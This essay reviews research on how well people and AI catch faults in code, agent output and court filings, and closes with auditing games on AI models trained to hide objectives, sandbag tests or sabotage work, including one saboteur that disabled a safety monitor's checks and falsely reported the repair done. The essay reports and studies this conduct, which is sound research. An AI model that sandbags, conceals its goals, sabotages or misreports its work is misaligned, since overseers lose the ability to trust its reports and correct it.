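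A larger field study, *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan and colleagues, 2025), examined 4,335 pull requests in industry. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), developers acted on many of the AI's comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

Yang and colleagues themselves tested much newer models. They wanted to know whether AI reviewers are good enough for a "lights-off" factory, where AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The researchers gave each pull request to AI agents without telling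 them that it contained a bug. The agents could search the rest of the program and run code. An agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the known bug.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. An agent running Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. This suggests that bugs that are harder for people tend to be harder for the agent too, although the two sets of bugs may differ in other ways.

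The researchers write that humans alone catch 50% of these bugs and that humans and the agent together would catch 82.1%. They built half the benchmark from bugs that reviewers had caught and half from bugs that reviewers had missed, so the 50% is a result of that choice and not a measured detection rate. The 82.1% is correct only if people who could see the agent's comments would still catch everything they had caught without them. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would.

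The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms either. Opus 5 made about six comments on each pull request, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The other comments could have described real faults, raised trivial complaints or been wrong, and in practice somebody would have to read them all.

Performance fell by as much as 25.5% when Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 pull requests from one large company's private code. Finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project, which explains part of the drop. The models' training data may also have included some of the open-source code, or even the fixes, but couldn't have included the private code, which would also help explain the drop.

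Across the leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. When they missed it, they had usually opened the right file but failed to understand what was wrong. They rarely ran the code, and they sometimes believed what its author had written about it. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described its intended behavior.

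Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can replace human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes. They want a person to keep the final decision on more consequential ones.

### Heartbleed

When a reviewer misses a quantity that the code fails to check, the results can be far worse in real software than in an experiment. OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011, its developers accepted a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with its length, and the second sends the same message back.

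The new code didn't compare a message's stated length with its actual length. An attacker could send a one-byte message, claim it was about 64,000 bytes long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

Another OpenSSL developer had reviewed the change before accepting it. Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, later told the *Sydney Morning Herald* that he had forgotten to check a length and that the reviewer apparently hadn't noticed either. The faulty version came out in March 2012. Anyone could read the code, but the public didn't learn of the bug until April 2014, after researchers at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon had each found it.

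The OpenSSL failure shows that a serious fault can remain in a widely used program for two years while everything appears to work. We can't estimate from one failure how often OpenSSL's reviewers missed faults.

### A company that doubled its output

Companies usually can't count the faults their reviewers miss, so they often track how many changes are merged and how many they later have to undo. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

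The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

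He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although a footnote gives a decline from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality stayed the same.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because reviewers decide what gets merged. If they become more lenient, they will merge more faulty changes, and the merge rate may stay the same or rise.

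The revert rate depends on how many changes are faulty, how many of those reviewers miss, and how many of the missed ones the team later notices and decides to undo. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pull requests are faulty, reviewers miss 40 of them, and the team later reverts half of those, or 20. If everyone then gets busier, reviewers might miss 80 and the team might revert only a quarter of them. That is still 20 reverts, although twice as many faulty changes got through. Similarly, if AI wrote fewer faulty changes than people did, reviewers could miss a larger share of them without causing more reverts.

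Teams often fix faults with new code, which doesn't count as a revert. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. Developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the company's code, but the researchers looked only at the next two weeks. Heartbleed would have passed both tests, since OpenSSL merged it and nobody reverted it for two years.

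### Other field data

Data from public projects don't show clearly whether people read AI-written code less carefully. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests co-written by a person and an AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across 224 organisations, the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. But this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come mainly from a few people who submit many pull requests.

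Other results suggest more scrutiny of agent-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares pull requests from five AI agents with human ones. Projects merged the agents' pull requests faster on average, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones.

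Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. If a developer asks an agent to write a change, reads the result and merges it, one researcher might count this as a human review of the agent's work, and another as an author approving their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code. The second interpretation seems to fit the definition of an audit better, because the developer took part in building the change. All these figures concern finished changes, not how well programmers supervise an agent while it works.

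Yang and colleagues cite research in which software had fewer defects after release when more people reviewed it. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects by Thompson and Wagner, who concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Braz and colleagues also cite a study of Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, that contradicted earlier findings that more reviews and reviewers improve security. These studies are observational. Well-run projects probably review more and also do other things that prevent defects, which would make review look more useful than it is. Teams may also assign more reviewers to risky changes, which would have the opposite effect.

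These results are compatible with the low detection rates in experiments, because a reviewer who finds half of the faults would still reduce the number of defects in the released software.

Agarwal and colleagues list several reasons for reviewing code besides finding bugs, including spreading knowledge through a team, training new members and keeping people aware of their colleagues' work. In research that Tufano and colleagues cite, 77% of the issues that reviewers raised concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, and 23% concerned whether it worked. A team that handed all its reviewing to an AI could lose these benefits even if the AI caught every bug.

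A team that stops reading code might lose some of its ability to check the AI. In a 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the planted vulnerability, after the researchers accounted for differences in experience and security knowledge. Better reviewers may get more reviewing to do, but if practice is part of the reason, people who stop reading code will get worse at reviewing it.

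## Experiments on people checking automated work

Developers who started from GPT-4's code reviews mostly commented on the places it had already flagged. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people monitor machines, and their experiments help explain this behaviour. The early experiments looked at people supervising machines, and newer ones have also looked at people reviewing an AI's finished work.

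### Watching for rare events

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals on long watches. In the experiment he published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice as far as usual, and they had to report the jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session.

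Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The double jumps were as easy to see at the end as at the start, so the change was in the people watching. Mackworth found that a telephone call partway through could restore their performance. The decline also depends on the task. In a later experiment, 48 men watched displays with 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours, and only those with 16 became slower to respond over time.

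People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and about 30% when only 1% did, partly because they gave up sooner when targets were rare.

If reviewers behave the same way, they will search least thoroughly when the work is good. A clean report would still be more trustworthy when faults are rare. If the volunteers searched 1,000 images, 500 of them with targets, and raised no false alarms, they would call 535 images clear and be wrong about 35 of them (6.5%). If only 10 images had targets, they would call 993 clear and be wrong about 3 (0.3%). This improvement comes entirely from the targets being rarer, since the volunteers would miss 30%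 of them instead of 7%.

Reading code takes different skills from searching pictures, so the effect may be smaller in code review. In most of the code review experiments, though, every program contained a planted fault. If reviewers are less thorough when faults are rare, those experiments overestimate how many faults people find in routine work.

### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people stop checking a machine that behaves consistently. In a flight simulator, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed the same for some volunteers and kept changing for others. Those whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures.

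When monitoring was the volunteers' only task, however, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So complacency seems to arise partly because other tasks compete for people's attention, and they look less often at the part a machine has been handling. Programmers who do something else while a coding agent works are in a similar position.

Other experiments have measured automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Its users made errors of omission, missing events because the computer hadn't flagged them, and errors of commission, following wrong recommendations that their instruments contradicted.

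Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had a computer aid. It reports that the aided students had far lower response rates than those who relied on the instruments alone.

Skitka's research report *Automation* compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. It attributes the errors of omission to the aid's presence, because people without one did not make them in the same way. But the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly.

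Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose people respond correctly to 90% of events without the aid. With it, they respond correctly to 95% of events when it works and 60% when it fails. They would do better with the aid as long as it failed on fewer than one event in seven. This calculation assumes that all events are equally serious, which may not be true.

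Someone who has verified a hundred correct recommendations from a machine also has good reason to spend less time checking the next one. Alberdi et al. argue that the term "over-reliance" can obscure why people make these errors, and that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, don't address every cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey that found complacency in both experts and novices and found it was hard to reduce through training.

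Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated much of this in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must watch for failures, which people do badly over long periods, and take over in emergencies, which are the hardest part of the job. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator gets little practice for emergencies. Companies also install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then expect the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

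Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise industrial plants. Safety drivers and remote assistants for self-driving cars now have much the same job. Her point that operators lose skills they rarely use may apply to reviewers too.

### A coding agent with silent faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an AI coding agent's work. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python programming tasks. In each task, they asked the agent to write a function, such as one that totals a member's charges. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They had to run a set of automated checks and could move on only once the code passed.

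The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault, which made the checks fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it had a silent fault, which the checks didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

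Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed it.

In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, see that the total wasn't zero and realise what that meant, or else spot the mistake by reading the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task:

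| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked more, but without testing a specific risk | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested any specific way the code might be wrong. Most of them had done something beyond the required checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. A record of extra tests is therefore weak evidence that a developer ran the right ones.

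Experienced developers take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. The researchers found that developers sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, and describe the developers' aim as "efficient, not perfect, oversight".

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the time participants spent was a better guide to success than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. When they caught the fault, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Their own reports of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat informative too. Those who caught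 one silent fault and missed the other usually said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

Only seven of the participants rated themselves as advanced programmers, and they fixed 57% of their silent faults. The 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and the six beginners fixed 17%. A professional team might do better than the participants did overall. More experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

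The choice of fault mattered even more. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 tasks, but only 1 of 12 fixed a scheduling error that merged two classes when one started exactly as the other ended. A different set of six faults could easily have produced a rate much higher or lower than 39%.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do additional checks, but they recognised more of the faults. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Programmers at work rarely get such prompt feedback on what they missed, so 28% may be closer to their usual performance. However, some participants said they made less effort because the tasks were low-stakes.

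The researchers also looked at whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. People may become careful after a failure and relax as soon as the agent succeeds again.

But if that were the whole explanation, the rate should have fallen back to around the usual 39%, not to 9%. The 11 tasks came from only six people. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of the silent faults that came before a visible failure as of those that came after one.

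### When AI help makes reviewers better

If people don't know where to look, a better display of the AI's work might help them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies at Microsoft Research with 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps with screenshots.

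In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The researchers then tried several ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison isn't reliable. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a process can look sensible in outline even if the agent carried out one of the steps badly.

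For the final study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary one. When they found an error, they took about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

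The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because participants rejected fewer correct answers. The study found no sign that the new display improved the detection rate, though with only 12 participants it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers suspect that the display's green check marks, which sometimes appeared beside requirements the agent hadn't really met, contributed to the false confidence.

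AI help worked better in a study of default judgments, which are rulings for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes per debt case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to collect. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused 4% of them outright.

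They then trained 66 law students to review such cases and gave them all the same list of requirements. Some students, chosen at random, also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations that they could look up in the case file. These students judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The results by requirement imply that students without AI caught 67 of 89 defects (75%) and those with it caught 75 (84%). Six of the eight additional catches were for one requirement, that the plaintiff not request more than in the original complaint. Students had ten minutes per case, and the researchers counted any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so some misses by students without AI may be due to slowness rather than poor judgment.

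Even so, this result is better than usual. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the court study, the students with AI were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though the advantage wasn't statistically significant. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some.

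In the court study, the AI served as a second reviewer of filings that debt buyers had written. In the studies of coding and browsing agents, however, people checked the AI's own work, often using its account of what it had done.

That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4 was also a second reviewer in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, and developers who saw its reviews found no more of the planted issues than developers who didn't. But GPT-4's reviews contained only 42% of those issues, while the court AI was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement.

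The court AI's answers were also easy to check. If the AI quoted a date of last payment, a student could open the cited page to check it. Without the AI, the student might have had to search about 55 pages for the date. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help is most promising for tasks like this, where verifying an answer is faster than finding one. The students saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for specific facts.

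A requirement for a computer program usually applies to every possible input, so a reviewer can't confirm it by looking up a single passage. The participants who missed the refund error had a full list of requirements and code that passed its checks, but they needed an example that nobody had tried.

### Faults of omission

Omissions are especially hard to catch because there is no suspicious passage for a reviewer to notice. AI reviewers also struggle with them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it, and had a range of AI models and two commercial reviewing tools look for them.

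The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader should ask whether they had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

These figures also show that the systems' misses weren't independent. Litvak lists results for 11 systems, some of them the same model with different settings. If their misses had been independent, all 11 would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 times, so even one such miss among 100 errors would have been unlikely.

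Litvak didn't test human reviewers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught the seven deletions. He didn't measure false alarms either, though GPT-5.5's best run produced 512 comments on the ten papers. He used another AI to match comments to the planted errors and checked only some of its results. He also made the errors harder to find after the models caught early versions too easily, so 71% isn't an estimate of the share of ordinary errors they would catch.

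Checking work against a specification also won't reveal what the specification itself omits, as in the example of the fire-suppression system. Ghanem argues that this is one reason to keep people involved even when machines do most of the checking. Someone has to decide what the system should do, and he thinks that decision belongs to the people it serves. But having the authority to correct a specification doesn't make them good at noticing what it lacks.

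### Laws that rely on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

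These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law that took effect that month postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The experiments give reason to doubt that people can avoid automation bias just by being aware of it. Many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* relied on the automated checks even though they knew the checks were incomplete. Requiring two people to confirm a match may help, but both start from the same machine suggestion, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

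In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that promising human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto the person who was supposed to catch them. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

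The results for coding and browsing agents support Green's doubts about relying on people to catch errors, but the court study shows that his conclusion doesn't hold for every task. The court study is also roughly the kind of evidence he wanted agencies to produce, although its participants were students who had more time per case than court staff have.

In a 2026 proposal for making oversight effective, Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations should explicitly appoint overseers, train them, and give them enough time and the power to intervene. They would judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also distinguish between taking over when an AI fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. An arrangement that achieves one of these goals may fail at another.

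Ghanem's conditions address complacency and automation bias more directly. He says reviewers should form their own judgment before they see the machine's, practise regularly without its help, and be independent of the people who built the system. He cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI when they had to commit to an answer first. Committing first takes time, however, and would remove much of the speed advantage that the law students gained.

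He also recommends mixing planted faults into reviewers' ordinary work. This would give them something to find, which might counteract the effect that Wolfe observed, and would let an organisation estimate its own detection rate. Ghanem would compare how often reviewers miss the AI's own faults with how often they miss faults planted independently of it. If they missed 40% of the AI's faults and 20% of the others, the ratio of 2 would suggest that reviewers tend to overlook the same things as the AI. It could also mean that the planted faults were easier to spot. Whoever plants the faults therefore has to make them as hard to spot as the AI's own, and also has to remove them all before the system goes into use.

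## Experiments on finding hidden faults in AI models

AI researchers also plant faults in models to test how well auditors detect them. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, such as a secret goal, and another team tries to work out what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can check whether the auditors are right. The results are the nearest thing to a measured detection rate for AI audits.

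Each game produces little data, though. A code reviewer can look for several planted faults in one sitting, while a model in an auditing game usually has only one, and a team may spend days on the game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, adds that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible.

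### A model with a secret objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams investigate a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* attributes dozens of the model's odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips, to a hidden motivation. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes that motivation as pleasing reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. An auditor who noticed the chocolate therefore still had to find the motivation behind it. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to conceal its objective, so asking it directly was unlikely to work.

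Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. With so few teams, this 75% detection rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

One technique that helped was the sparse autoencoder. A neural network produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these down into features that people can often interpret, such as one that is active when the text is about government regulation. Auditors can use it only if they have access to the model's internals, which a chat window doesn't provide.

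Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent and compared how well it did with different tools. Tools for interpreting the model's internals and a tool for searching its training data were key to winning. The training data was especially useful to search because it included the material used to plant the objective. An ordinary model's training data may contain no such clue.

Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden objective without its training data. Some AI agents did so in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), using a tool that describes the model's activations in English, but most attempts failed. The technology site Noqta (2026) reports success rates of 12 to 15% with the tool and under 3% for the comparison agents.

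### A game with innocent models

Every team in that game investigated a model with a planted fault, so the result doesn't measure how often auditors would report a fault in a sound one. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested this in a game about sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than one could. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could end up with too few.

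In the main game of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The team could also give any of them odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in the models' activations.

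The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three innocent ones. A model they flagged was less likely to be sandbagging (one in four) than a model picked at random (two in five). They relied heavily on the models' answers, where harmless habits looked suspicious. The probes gave correct warnings about one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust the probes.

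The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, and this exposed the sandbagging model they had missed. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any that may be present.

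This is another benefit of access to a model's weights, since someone who can only chat with a model can't retrain it. However, the game had only one team of auditors, and the people who prepared the models were trying to defeat them. In an earlier trial game, where the other team made little effort to defeat the auditors, the auditors' methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagging model.

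### Automated auditors

AI agents can play the same game many times, because each attempt starts without memory of the last. In 2025 Anthropic tested an agent on the game by Marks and colleagues, and it found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This result may be too optimistic, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent.

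Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of probing conversations with models and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. A person still had to read its many transcripts and decide which were concerning. A third agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had already named, which is easier than finding a fault nobody has described. In 88% of attempts, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it.

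AuditBench is a larger collection of models with planted faults. It contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on examples of it and others on documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

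The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. Its success rate varied widely with the tools it had:

| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
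| A tool that adjusts activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The agent could name ten possible behaviours at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. In practice somebody would have to investigate all ten, so these success rates don't measure how useful the agent's reports would be.

How the models were trained affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools it used. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the more effective training against confessing. Tools that work on a model's internals helped on the easiest group but made the agent slightly less successful on models with this stronger training.

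Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could provide good evidence without helping the agent. In one case, a sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for cheating. People in the experiment on silent coding faults also produced evidence of a fault without recognising it.

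No person took part in the AuditBench audits, although researchers had to filter some tools' output heavily before the agent could use it. Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than current models, so newer agents may use the same tools better.

In January 2026, Anthropic tested what a person adds to an audit of AI models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two models without this training. An automated agent then audited all five, using a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release, and produced about 2,100 transcripts.

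Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models from the agent's results. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three sabotaging models and below 50% for the other two. Someone tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them, many of which contained other bad behaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor had disabled the monitor's checks and reported that it was fixed.

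The saboteurs in this game didn't try to hide from auditors, which probably explains much of the difference from the sandbagging game. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. No single transcript would prove it, so auditors might have to compare a model's average performance across many tasks, which the researchers haven't seen their agents do effectively.

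How much Bowman contributed also depended on which models the saboteurs were compared with. The two innocent models behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases, so the saboteurs' high scores did not stand out. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out from their scores alone.

### Whether explanations help auditors

An explanation of a model's answer might lead an auditor to a fault they hadn't suspected. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on models that relied on misleading clues in their training data. For example, a model might learn to recognise an object by the blurred background that usually appears behind it. It covered explanations based on parts of the input, on broader concepts and on similar training examples.

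None of these explanations was effective when users didn't know what clue to look for, especially if the clue was hard to see, such as a background blur. Explanations that highlighted parts of the input could also make a model appear to rely on a misleading clue when it didn't. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more favourable about some explanations and proposed a way to compare how well they reveal unknown clues.

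Newer tools try to explain what happens inside language models. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, which uses one language model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The descriptions can still include false details, such as a king the text never mentions, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them in other ways.

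The researchers used this tool to investigate a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired questions translated into English with answers in the original language.

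Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may not have needed the tool to find the cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described this case and three others that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published, but left out the causes. A Claude Opus model could guess the cause in each case from the description.

Karvonen and colleagues then looked for other odd behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, the model Gemma read code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

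The four researchers showed AI agents many such cases, each with a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. These agents did no better than those that saw only the conversation. Each researcher had helped develop at least one of the tools, which makes the negative result more credible.

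All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted fault often adds something out of place to the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The causes they studied were usually part of the conversation, like the names "max" and "min". The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

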